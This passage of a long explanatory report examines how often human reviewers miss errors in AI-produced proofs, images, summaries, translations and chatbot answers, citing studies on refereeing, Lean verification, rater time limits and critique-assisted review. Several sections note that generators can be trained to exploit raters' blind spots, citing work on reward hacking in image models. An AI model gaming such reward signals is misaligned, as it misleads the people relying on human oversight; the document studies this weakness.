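Writing and citation were still weak. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition, and referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. Bad citations are a particular problem for a hurried reader because, as the June reports showed, the decisive gap in a proof is often in a step that relies on one.

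### Estimating the errors that both reviewers missed

Even a careful referee misses some errors, and all the referees of a proof might miss the same one. If two people review a proof separately, the overlap between the errors they find gives a rough idea of how many they both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer has then found half of the first reviewer's errors. If the second reviewer has also found half of all the errors, the total is twice 10, or 20. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four remain unseen. Counting those four raises the first reviewer's miss rate from 25%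 (4 of 16) to 40% (8 of 20).

The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. The second assumption is nearly always false, and it usually makes the estimate too low. In the Guth example, all three referees noticed the invented theorem. An error like that adds to the overlap but is very little evidence of how well the referees would find a subtle one.

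The effect can be large. In the same example, suppose that five of the six shared errors are so plain that any reviewer would find them. Without those five, the first reviewer found 7 errors and the second found 5, with only 1 in common. The estimate for the harder errors is then 7 × 5 / 1 = 35. Adding the five plain ones gives a total of 40, which leaves an estimated 24 unseen errors instead of four. An estimate based on a single shared error is very uncertain, but the plain errors clearly made the reviewers look more thorough than they were.

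Other departures from the assumptions affect the estimate too. Reviewers who talk to each other will report more of the same errors, which also lowers the estimate, while reviewers with different specialties may report fewer of the same errors, which raises it. The overlap gives no information about errors that neither reviewer is able to find.

Applying the method to First Proof would take some work, because the editors' summaries give verdicts and main objections instead of matched lists of errors. The figures of 12, 10 and 6 are therefore only an illustration. For one solution, a referee said that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix all the issues, while another referee named two specific gaps. Anyone applying the method would have to decide which of these complaints refer to the same error. A referee who has found a fatal flaw also has little reason to keep looking,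 so the rejected proofs probably contain errors that nobody listed.

### What machine-checked proof changes

Careful refereeing is difficult to scale up. First Proof needed thirty experts for 39 solutions. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that within four days, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which they describe as normal for research mathematics. Those 17 are about 5% of the total, but the true share with errors may be higher, because four days is very little time to examine hundreds of research papers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an automatic checker, OSVerify, found mistakes that OpenAI's internal review had missed in eleven other OpenAI preprints, although the main conclusions survived.

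With a *proof assistant*, a person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called the kernel tests whether every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean, the best-known proof assistant among AI developers, checks routine calculations as strictly as the hardest steps. Any theorem the proof cites must have its own checked proof, so a citation can't hide a gap.

The most striking example so far is the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released on 20 November 2026. Under the hypothesis, all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a known set of "trivial" ones, have a real part of exactly one half. The function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. At 400 lines an hour, the speed used earlier for program code, one person would need 42,500 hours to read the proof's 17 million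 lines, or more than twenty years of full-time work.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that both the statement and the proof were correct. They had made four checks that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed about a week before the proof appeared.

The first was whether the formal statement of the hypothesis was right. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted it. The second was whether the code compiled. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.

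The third check was whether the code proved that particular statement. 新智元 (2026) explains in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* that someone could make a false proof appear valid by quietly changing a definition or adding an axiom in a huge body of code. The community therefore wrote the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement.

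The last check guarded against faults in Lean itself. Lean's official kernel once had a bug that affected its reliability, and the developers fixed it within four hours of its discovery. Several independently written checkers examined the exported file of the Riemann proof, one of them in three minutes and 15 seconds.

Only the first of these checks required people to think closely about the mathematics, and the statement they had to examine is a few lines long. Checking that statement is a much better use of limited attention than looking for a false step among 17 million lines, but it does not help anyone understand why the hypothesis is true. 科学网 (2026), in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证*, reports that the version in ordinary language is more than 250,000 pages long and that Alpöge has not released it because of its length.

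The formal statement is now the main place where an error can go unnoticed. Suppose someone wants to prove that *every* even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes *some* even number by mistake. The equation 4 = 2 + 2 proves the mistaken version, and the kernel will accept it. Real mismatches, such as an extra assumption or a missing case, can be much harder to see. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Solvers to Research* that a formal translation can compile, and even have a valid proof, while changing the meaning of the original problem.

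The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case, because it is famous and experts had already checked its formal statement. Most problems need a new formal statement, which somebody has to compare with the original. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

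Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set AI agents to work on 45,232 open problems, has had this problem on a larger scale. Number 10's sceptical blog post *SP-03* (2026) reports that thousands of entries that passed the mechanical check still need further judgement, and that many answered the wrong question. In those cases the proof was valid, and the mistake could be found only by reading the statement. The post gives no error rate.

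## What do people miss in an AI-generated image when they look only briefly?

In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) report that people recognise an AI-generated image as generated about 72% of the time when they see it for one second, and about 82% of the time when they see it for 20 seconds. They assigned the viewing times at random, so the gain comes from the longer look and not from differences in who chooses to look longer.

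### Which faults need a longer look

The researchers put 450 generated images and 149 real photographs on a public website. Of the 50,444 people who took part, 37,568 were in the main phase, which produced the results here. Participants said whether each image was real or generated and then learned the right answer. After a participant's first five images, the site showed each new one for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or with no time limit.

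Kamali and colleagues sorted the visible faults, or artifacts, into five kinds:

- Anatomical: a hand has extra fingers, or a neck is far too long.
- Stylistic: skin looks waxy, or the whole picture looks like a film still.
- Functional: an object could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket.
- Physical: shadows fall in different directions, or a reflection doesn't match the person in front of the mirror.
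- Sociocultural: people do something very unlikely, such as wearing swimsuits at a funeral.

They then labelled the faults in the 218 generated images that people found hardest. Many had more than one kind. At one second, people recognised 55% of the images with functional faults, 59% of those with anatomical faults and 60% of those with stylistic ones. Functional faults also gained the most from unlimited time, 18% compared with 11% for each of the other two. If these are percentage points, images with functional faults went from the hardest group to the easiest, at 73%. If they are relative gains, all three groups ended up at about 65% to 67%. In both cases, functional faults were at a disadvantage mainly when people had to hurry. (Physical and sociocultural faults were too rare for a useful comparison.)

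Functional faults are often away from the main subject, and viewers have to know how the object works to notice them. When participants explained their answers, about 61% of their comments referred to anatomy and only 21% to function, although functional faults were the most common kind in the labelled images. This comparison is rough because an AI model sorted the comments, which also covered easier images.

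An earlier study suggests why people are more likely to accept an image as real after only a glance. Moeßner and Adel (2024), in *Human vs. AI*, asked 200 people which parts of an image had influenced their decision. People pointed to a specific area 65% of the time when they correctly identified a generated image, but relied on their general impression 71% of the time when they correctly accepted a real photograph. They also paid more attention to clearly separate objects than to the background. One second is probably enough to form a general impression, but it leaves little time to search for a suspicious area.

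### Why accuracy alone can mislead

A viewer can correctly identify more generated images just by calling more images generated, without getting better at telling them from real ones. Participants showed this bias at first, calling 63% of images generated, but it shrank after a few images.

Researchers separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

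d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of generated images that people call generated, and the false alarm rate is the share of real photographs that they call generated. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. People who are only guessing have a d′ of 0, however often they say "generated".

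With one second to look, participants correctly classified about 72% of real photographs and 72% of generated images, so the false alarm rate was about 28% and d′ was about 1.17 (0.583 + 0.583). Accuracy on real photographs levelled off at about 77% by five seconds, while accuracy on generated images continued to rise.

| Viewing time | Correct on generated images | Correct on real photographs | d′ |
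|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% | 1.17 |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% | 1.48 |
| 10 seconds | 80% | about 77% | 1.58 |
| 20 seconds | 82% | about 77% | 1.65 |

When people had 20 seconds to look instead of one, they correctly identified 82% of the generated images and wrongly rejected about 23% of the real photographs, fewer than at one second. The longer look therefore helped them tell the images apart and didn't just make them more suspicious. If d′ had stayed at its one-second value of 1.17, they would have wrongly rejected 40% of the real photographs to reach the same 82%. About two-thirds of the improvement in d′ came between one and five seconds. The d′ values are rough because they combine many people and images of very different difficulty.

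### Recognising an image is not the same as finding a fault

The experiment measured whether people recognised an image as generated, which is only a proxy for whether they noticed its errors. A viewer may decide a picture is generated because of its glossy skin and never see the slack guitar strings. Another may notice an odd hand but blame the camera angle.

If we treat the 20-second look as the careful check, the miss rate at one second is about 12%, since accuracy fell by 10 percentage points from 82% (10/82). The true rate for these images is probably higher, because some correct answers at one second were lucky guesses and 20 seconds is still a short time to examine a crowded scene.

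The rate for ordinary generated images could be lower, because the researchers picked the 450 images from more than 3,000 for not looking generated at first glance. They later excluded any image that more than 90% of viewers got right. To measure the effect of this selection, they generated 482 more images from 39 of the same prompts and kept them all. The hand-picked images were harder to recognise than 84% of the unselected ones.

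The generators also date from 2024, and later studies disagree about how well people do with newer images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested 165 people on pictures of men and women, half from a later version of Midjourney and half real. They were right only 54% of the time (d′ of about 0.19) and took an average of 7.3 seconds per image. Fast answers were close to guesses and slower ones were more accurate, but people chose their own pace, so the slower participants may have been more skilled or more motivated. The test had only 120 images, and Pavão selected the most realistic result from several attempts at each prompt.

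*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found much better performance. Its 1,664 participants were right 85% of the time when telling real photographs from portraits made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, two generators available in July 2025. On phones, they typically answered in about three seconds. The researchers did not hand-pick the most convincing portraits, which may explain much of the difference from Pavão. Participants who relied on texture or a painting-like look tended to do better. This suggests that many of them recognised a generator's style, which would not help a reviewer find a malformed object in a picture already known to be generated.

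### Why people miss rare faults more often

Kim and Kim showed each participant ten generated portraits and ten real ones, but someone who checks the output of a good image generator may see a hundred sound images for each one with a serious fault. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In the experiment mentioned earlier, which *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* credits to Wolfe and colleagues (2005), misses rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

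*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change.

When faults are rare, a reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible will miss more of them. Suppose a reviewer finds 93% of faults and wrongly flags 7% of sound images, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 2.95. Among 1,000 images, 10 of them faulty, the reviewer makes about 70 mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms. If the reviewer becomes more cautious about flagging images and finds only 70% of faults, the same d′ implies a false alarm rate of about 0.8%. Total mistakes fall to about 11, but missed faults rise from fewer than one to three.

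More time may not prevent these misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that forcing people to answer more slowly did not help them find rare targets in one series of experiments. Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay did make people less cautious, but their own analysis found no reliable effect of time limits. Attention can also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering.

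The effect may be weaker for people who rate AI images than for participants in these experiments. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after each image whether they were right, and raters usually don't get such feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which may mean that some weak results were never published.

### How long raters look

Developers can train image generators on human ratings, much as they do language models. Raters usually compare two images made from the same prompt. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes 1.17 million such comparisons. For most pairs, 9 to 19 people each chose an image, considering its beauty, match with the prompt and overall coherence. Before starting, they had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Each rater's single choice does not record whether they noticed a fault.

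Raters can choose between two images in only a few seconds. Rapidata, a company that collects ratings through mobile apps, gathered more than two million votes for *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024). A session of up to three image pairs took 12.5 seconds on average, or about four seconds per pair in a full session. Raters took much longer in *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), where they compared whole sets of images for a presentation and spent an average of 106 seconds on each comparison.

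Rapidata's rankings also changed with the question people were asked. DALL-E 3 came second of four generators when people chose the image they preferred, but last when they chose the image with "fewer odd or impossible-looking things". Stable Diffusion rose from last to second. The scores were close, and an error had spoiled some of the Stable Diffusion images, but people evidently don't always prefer the generator with the fewest visible faults.

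Selecting training data for rater agreement can make hidden errors harder for a reward model to learn. Ma and colleagues trained their reward model mainly on pairs where raters strongly agreed. Two equally attractive images might differ only in a fault that 30% of raters notice. If those raters choose the image without the fault and the rest split evenly, it gets 65% of the votes. That is probably too little agreement for the pair to enter the training data, whereas an obvious error would have produced stronger agreement.

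### Asking raters to mark the faults

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, asked 27 trained raters to find the faults in each image before scoring it. The raters clicked on each implausible area and on any part that did not match the prompt. They then marked the words in the prompt that the image did not reflect and gave separate scores for plausibility, match with the prompt, beauty and overall quality. Three people marked each of about 18,000 images, which took around 3,000 hours in total, or about 3 minutes and 20 seconds per person for each image. That is some 50 times as long as a quick preference vote.

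The marks contained information largely missing from preference labels. PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, had almost no correlation with the raters' plausibility scores (0.01), while a model trained on the detailed feedback reached 0.69. PickScore did somewhat better on how well an image matched its prompt (0.35). The comparison puts PickScore at a slight disadvantage because it was trained to compare images made from the same prompt, and this test compared scores across different prompts.

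Liang and colleagues then used their model to improve Muse, an image generator. They had Muse make eight images for each of 12,564 prompts, kept the most plausible image for a prompt if its predicted score was high enough, and trained Muse further on those images. Six people compared the old and new versions on 100 other prompts. They judged the new version's images more plausible in 52% of comparisons and less plausible in 17%. The test was small, but it suggests that training can reduce faults that raters have pointed out.

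Even when marking an image, raters look at some parts more than others. The raters marked faces and hands more often than necessary, and the researchers had to remind them repeatedly to be less fussy about these areas. Similarly, people in the experiment by Kamali and colleagues commented mostly on anatomy. A generator trained on such marks could improve more at rendering hands than at rendering details like guitar strings.

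Liang and colleagues estimated that only about 10% of the images in the collection they drew on were free of faults. As generators improve, raters will have to look through more faultless images to find each fault, so the rarity effect may matter more.

Later projects have collected more detailed labels or tried to avoid most of the human work. *MagicMirror* (2025) contains 343,269 images labelled with specific kinds of artifact, and some also have descriptions of the faults written by people. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a small number of labelled examples to find a good instruction for an AI model that judges whether an image contains artifacts. By this measure, training on existing reward models did not meaningfully reduce artifacts, but the AI model may miss faults that a careful person would find. Ma and colleagues report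 fewer artifacts after training on their own reward model than on three older ones, although their evidence is a set of example images, not a count of faults.

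## Which errors in AI summaries do hurried readers overlook?

Hurried readers of an AI summary mostly overlook small changes of detail, conclusions that the source doesn't support, and omissions of important facts. A false sentence in a summary usually looks just like a true one, so readers need to compare it with the source to find the error, and people often read a summary because they haven't read the source. Omissions are even harder to notice because nothing in the summary shows that a fact is missing.

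### How much work it takes to find an error

Suppose an AI model summarises a report on a three-month trial of a new inhaler in 84 adults with mild asthma. The inhaler reduced attacks by 18%, and two people developed an irregular heartbeat. The table lists five ways the summary could go wrong, ordered roughly by how much work a reader must do to notice each one.

| Error | In the summary | What the reader has to do |
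|---|---|---|
| Contradiction inside the summary | The trial has 84 participants in one sentence and 96 in another | Read the summary attentively |
| Wrong detail | Attacks fell by 81% | Find one figure in the report |
| Unsupported inference | Patients slept better | Search the whole report to be sure it never mentions sleep |
| Overgeneralised finding | The inhaler prevents asthma attacks | Compare the claim with the size, length and participants of the trial |
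| Omission | No mention of the irregular heartbeats | Read the report and decide what matters |

The reader has to go back to the source to catch any of these errors except the first. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) reports that two graduate students who checked summaries sentence by sentence spent the most time finding the relevant passage.

As with ChatGPT's programming answers, clean prose gives readers little reason to look for errors. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists associated missing words and bad grammar with human authors, and took a "lack of mistakes" as a sign that a summary came from an AI model. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) found few complete fabrications. Most errors were subtle inaccuracies or unsupported inferences, and some largely accurate summaries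 gave wrong dates or put events in the wrong order. Longer summaries tended to seem more useful but were no more accurate.

### How many faulty summaries readers approve

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) compared several groups of reviewers on the same 96 AI summaries of short stories. The stories averaged 767 words, short enough to read easily in full. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, approved 97% of the summaries, and freelancers from the site Upwork approved 64%. The researchers approved 45% according to the paper's text, or 55% according to its detailed counts.

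They then had three freelancers judge every sentence separately, and combined the errors they found with those from two other methods. By this reference judgement, 60 of the 96 summaries contained an error. The Mechanical Turk workers had rejected only about three summaries, so their false approval rate was at least 95%. The freelancers who judged each sentence approved 25 of the 60 summaries with errors (42%), although they agreed with one another almost perfectly. Even the researchers, who spent about ten hours on the task and discussed every disagreement, approved 17 (28%).

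These groups differed in skill and motivation as well as effort, and none had a short time limit, so haste alone doesn't explain the gap between 95% and 28%. The gap shows how much a measured error rate depends on who does the checking.

The errors that every method caught tended to concern the main events of a story. In one summary, a boy agrees to go to rehab, but in the story he stays silent. The errors that some methods missed were often smaller. In one story, a man rejects a woman and his husband insults her, but in the summary the same man does both. In another, the narrator throws tracking devices out of a car window, but in the summary she forces a friend to do it. A reader who remembers these scenes only roughly will not notice the errors.

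Hard errors were also more common in faulty summaries from the newer models. At least one of the three freelancers missed the error in 15 of 20 faulty summaries from the three newer models, compared with 6 of 15 from the three older ones. The numbers are small, the two groups of models summarised different stories, and all six models are now old. Still, one would expect this pattern if better models first stop making the errors that everyone notices.

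Some reviewers may approve a summary even though they have noticed a false sentence. Strictly, a summary is faithful to its source only if every sentence is. If a true sentence scores 1 and a false one 0, the summary's strict score is the lowest of its sentence scores. A summary with two true sentences and one false one therefore scores 0, although its average is 0.67. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people's verdicts are closer to the minimum or the average. They had five AI models judge each sentence in four collections of summaries, where people had already given each summary an overall label. In two collections, the human labels followed the average more closely than the minimum whichever model judged the sentences. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

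Many of the differences were small. Mistakes by the AI judges also distort the minimum more than the average, although Zhang and colleagues checked 492 sentences by hand and concluded that the judges were accurate enough. In their second test, which is easier to interpret, they looked for summaries that people had approved but in which all five models flagged a sentence as false. These made up 2% to 40% of the approved summaries, depending on the collection. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences against the sources and confirmed that 61 were false. These included overstatements and statements attributed to the wrong person. The labels don't show whether the original reviewers missed these errors or noticed and forgave them.

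Haste can also make people see errors that aren't there. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers marked errors in short highlights drawn from longer descriptions. Only 24% passed the attention checks. Experts examined a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half, probably because workers who couldn't quickly find a detail in the source assumed it was made up.

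### What people miss when nobody sets a deadline

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment on errors in AI summaries. OpenAI trained a model to write short critiques of summaries and tested whether the critiques helped people find flaws. The model was a forerunner of the critic models that OpenAI later used on code.

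Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The model wrote some of the summaries, and contractors wrote others as well as they could. Contractors also wrote a third group, each with a deliberate flaw. They had instructions to make these answers clearly wrong but slow for a reader to recognise as wrong, for instance by contradicting something the text only implied or by leaving out an important detail.

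Other contractors then listed as many problems as they could find in each summary. Half the time they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

Evaluators found 27% of the planted flaws without help and 45% with the critiques, so they missed more than half even with help.

The critiques also lowered people's opinion of the model's own summaries. Unaided reviewers found something to criticise in 54% of these summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. With critiques, they found something to criticise in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. Most of the additional problems were minor, and the largest group was missing information. This fits the idea that readers seldom notice an omission unless someone points it out.

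Some of the extra criticisms could have been wrong, since people may accept a plausible complaint without checking it. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked the contractors who had planted the flaws to judge every criticism of their summaries. The contractors considered 71% valid when the reviewer had seen the model's suggestions and 73% when the reviewer had not. The suggestions therefore made little difference to validity, but the contractors rejected more than a quarter of the criticisms in both cases.

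Casper and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people miss over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries even with unlimited time. The closest figure in the experiment is the 73%, but it refers to flaws that people planted in human-written summaries. Like the bugs planted in code, these flaws could be harder to spot than natural errors. The 73% also covers planted flaws in general, whereas "critical" was the highest of the experiment's four severity ratings.

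"Unlimited time" also needs qualifying. The reviewers had no deadline, and OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they had no financial reason to rush. Their instructions were to take enough time to cover all possible criticisms in at least 90% of cases, but also to read only as much of the text as they needed. In an earlier version of the experiment, unaided reviewers averaged about six minutes per summary. The texts in the main experiment were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long, which would take 6 to 12 minutes to read once at 250 words a minute. If the reviewers worked at a similar pace, many can't have read the whole text closely.

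The experiment shows that removing the deadline isn't enough to make people find most hidden errors. It doesn't show how many they would miss after reading every line. The critiques helped people find a larger share of the planted flaws without appreciably changing the time they spent, so part of the difficulty was knowing where to look.

### Questions that skimming cannot answer

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) used a time limit to identify questions that readers can't answer by skimming. The questions are multiple-choice and cover stories and articles of about 1,500 to 6,000 words. Answering one is much like checking a claim in a summary, because the reader has to find the relevant part of a long text and understand it.

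Five people answered each question under a time limit. They read the question and its four possible answers, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for words, and five more seconds to choose after it disappeared. A separate group of three to five people had no time limit and took 50 to 60 minutes to read the whole text and answer all 20 questions about it.

A question in QuALITY counts as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong, but the untimed readers agreed on an answer and thought the question was clear. Of the 6,737 questions, 3,360 (49.9%) are hard. When new people read a sample of the texts without a time limit, their majority answer was right for 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones. This suggests that the hurried readers missed the hard questions largely for lack of time. Other researchers later used QuALITY in experiments on training.

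The people who wrote the questions earned bonuses for hard ones, so the 49.9% does not measure how often hurried readers would err on ordinary questions. Skimming still helped considerably. If all the hurried readers had guessed among the four answers, most of the group would have been wrong on about 90% of the questions.

Most of the hard questions depended on only part of the text. When the untimed readers estimated how much of the text each question required, they said at least a third in 26% of their ratings for hard questions, compared with 22% for easy ones. Many hurried readers probably failed because they couldn't find or interpret a fairly short stretch of text in 40 seconds. A word search quickly finds a name or a date but helps little with a question about why a character acts a certain way. Hard questions were also more common for fiction (55%) than for articles from the magazine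 *Slate* (40%). A false date in a summary may therefore be easy to catch if the reader thinks to check it, but catching a false motive takes a proper reading.

### What careful audits find

Audits by people with enough time show roughly how many errors a hurried reader could miss. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised one of the largest. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had a serious problem with sources, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information.

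Like the bad citations in the mathematical proofs, source problems are easy to overlook because a reader has to open the linked page to find them. But the audit measured how often the assistants made errors, not how often ordinary readers missed them. The EBU and BBC also report improvements since an earlier BBC study, although the two studies aren't directly comparable.

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about a narrower task. These browsers summarise a given article, so they don't have to find the right sources, and they are newer than the assistants in the EBU audit. GPT-5.5 compared each sentence of a summary with the article, and its verdicts matched human labels for 94% of 880 sentences. This check can't detect omissions, so a summary can leave out the article's main point and still pass.

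Checking a summary of a whole book takes far more work. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided much of it by hiring 14 people who had already read new novels for pleasure. An AI model broke 130 summaries of 26 books into 3,158 separate claims, and the readers checked each claim against the book. Checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours.

The annotators judged 91% of the claims from Claude 3 Opus to be faithful, compared with 69% to 78% for the other four models. Since a summary contained about 23 claims, even Claude 3 Opus made about two per summary that the book didn't fully support. Only five summaries from any of the models had no such claim. The models are from early 2024, so these error rates are out of date, but the kinds of error are still informative.

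The most common false claims concerned the state of a character or a relationship. In one summary, a man's father presses him to join the family business, but in the book the father bribes people to get him his dream job. Readers could refute 37% of the false claims directly from the text. Refuting another 50% required indirect reasoning, often from several passages, so a person who looked up a single sentence would probably have missed the error.

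The readers also complained of important omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 85% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Depending on the model, between a third and two-thirds of the summaries left out key events. The people most likely to want a summary could not notice these omissions, because they had not read the book.

Doctors who review AI-drafted replies to patients are better placed to catch errors, because they can compare a draft with medical records they know how to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in real pilot projects used few of the drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before being sent. This suggests that the doctors did not just approve the drafts without checking them. But the amount of editing is weak evidence of how many errors they caught, because a doctor can shorten a reply or make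 it friendlier and still leave a wrong dose in it.

### When quick scores favour the wrong translation

Machine translation is the clearest example of quick scores and careful checks favouring different systems. A translation, like a summary, can read well and still misrepresent its source.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, re-examined entries from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. Professional translators identified up to five errors in each segment, which was usually a sentence. A major error added 5 points to the segment's score and most minor ones added 1, so a sentence with a serious mistranslation and an awkward phrase scored 6. A segment too garbled to analyse scored 25. The researchers also collected simple ratings from 0 to 6 from crowd workers and a separate group of professional translators.

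The researchers compared ten translations in each of two language directions, without telling the raters that some were by humans. The table shows how the rank of four translations depended on the method.

| Translation | Competition score | Crowd, 0–6 rating | Professionals, 0–6 rating | Professionals, error marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, second human translator | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
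| Chinese to English, DiDi_NLP | 2nd | 9th | 9th | 9th |
| Chinese to English, THUNLP | 8th | 1st | 7th | 7th |
| English to German, reworded human translation | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |

The competition ranked the second human translator's work last of the nine Chinese-to-English translations it had scored, but the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Across all the Chinese-to-English entries, the competition's ranking correlated negatively with the ranking from error marking.

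The reworded German translation shows one way this can happen. Linguists had changed the wording and sentence structure of an existing translation as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easy to rate. A rater can quickly match a literal translation to the original word by word, but has to understand both texts to see that a free translation is correct.

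Something other than haste could also explain the reversal. The crowd workers who rated Chinese-to-English translations in the competition never saw the Chinese text. They compared each translation with a human one, so they could easily have marked down a correct translation for using different words. The English-to-German raters included both researchers and translators.

The professionals' simple ratings produced almost the same ranking of systems as their detailed error marking, which suggests that the raters' expertise mattered more than the method for ranking whole systems. For individual segments, the correlation between the two methods was only about 0.5, so a quick expert rating is a much weaker guide to a single translation than to a system's average over hundreds of them.

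Expert error marking has since become the usual standard for testing automatic measures of translation quality, according to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023). It is more consistent than simpler methods, but experts still disagree fairly often, with agreement between pairs of raters of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English.

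## How closely do the people who rate AI answers look?

Many people who rate AI answers have only a few minutes for each one, and some spend only seconds. Most of the evidence comes from journalists and academic researchers, because AI developers publish very little about how long their raters take. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that available preference datasets often include timestamps but rarely show how long a rater had been working, when they took breaks or how heavy their workload was.

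### Contract raters

Alba (2023) reports in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* that some of Google's contract raters had as little as three minutes to check an answer. Six of them said they assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without special expertise. Pay started at $14 an hour.

The written guidelines didn't require a careful check either. Raters judging helpfulness were supposed to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, but the guidelines stated, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one example, an answer about Michael Jackson gave 1983 as the release year of a film that came out in 1988. The guidelines noted the mistake but classed it as minor. Some errors therefore survive even when a rater finds them, because the guidelines instruct raters to excuse them.

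Google replied that some of these workers may have been rating tone or presentation instead of accuracy, that the ratings did not directly affect Bard's output, and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. It also disputed the workers' claim that an automatic system flagged them for being slow. The report relies on accounts from a few workers and internal documents, so it shows that three-minute deadlines existed but not how common they were.

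Reports from 2025 describe similar conditions at GlobalLogic, another Google contractor. Particle News' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*, which summarises WIRED's reporting, mentions timers of about five minutes. Raters hired directly earned $28 to $32 an hour, and those hired through agencies earned $18 to $22. The Nation (2025) reports that there were about 1,400 raters and that agency workers earned about two-thirds as much as their directly hired colleagues. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions.

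If a rater has five minutes to compare two 500-word answers, reading both once at 250 words a minute takes four minutes. That leaves one minute to check any facts and choose between the answers.

### Public voters and feedback buttons

On Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They are unpaid and can vote as quickly as they like. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built the site, compared some of these votes with the judgements of graduate students instructed to check facts carefully. The voters agreed with the students 72% to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with one another 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

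That gap is fairly small, but it comes from comparing GPT-4 Turbo with two weaker models. Voters may find it much harder to choose between two strong models whose answers differ only in a hidden error.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots require even less effort. A click shows that the user liked or disliked the answer, but not whether they checked it. Someone who asks for medical or legal information often can't tell whether the answer is right, and may not find out until much later.

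### Paid experts

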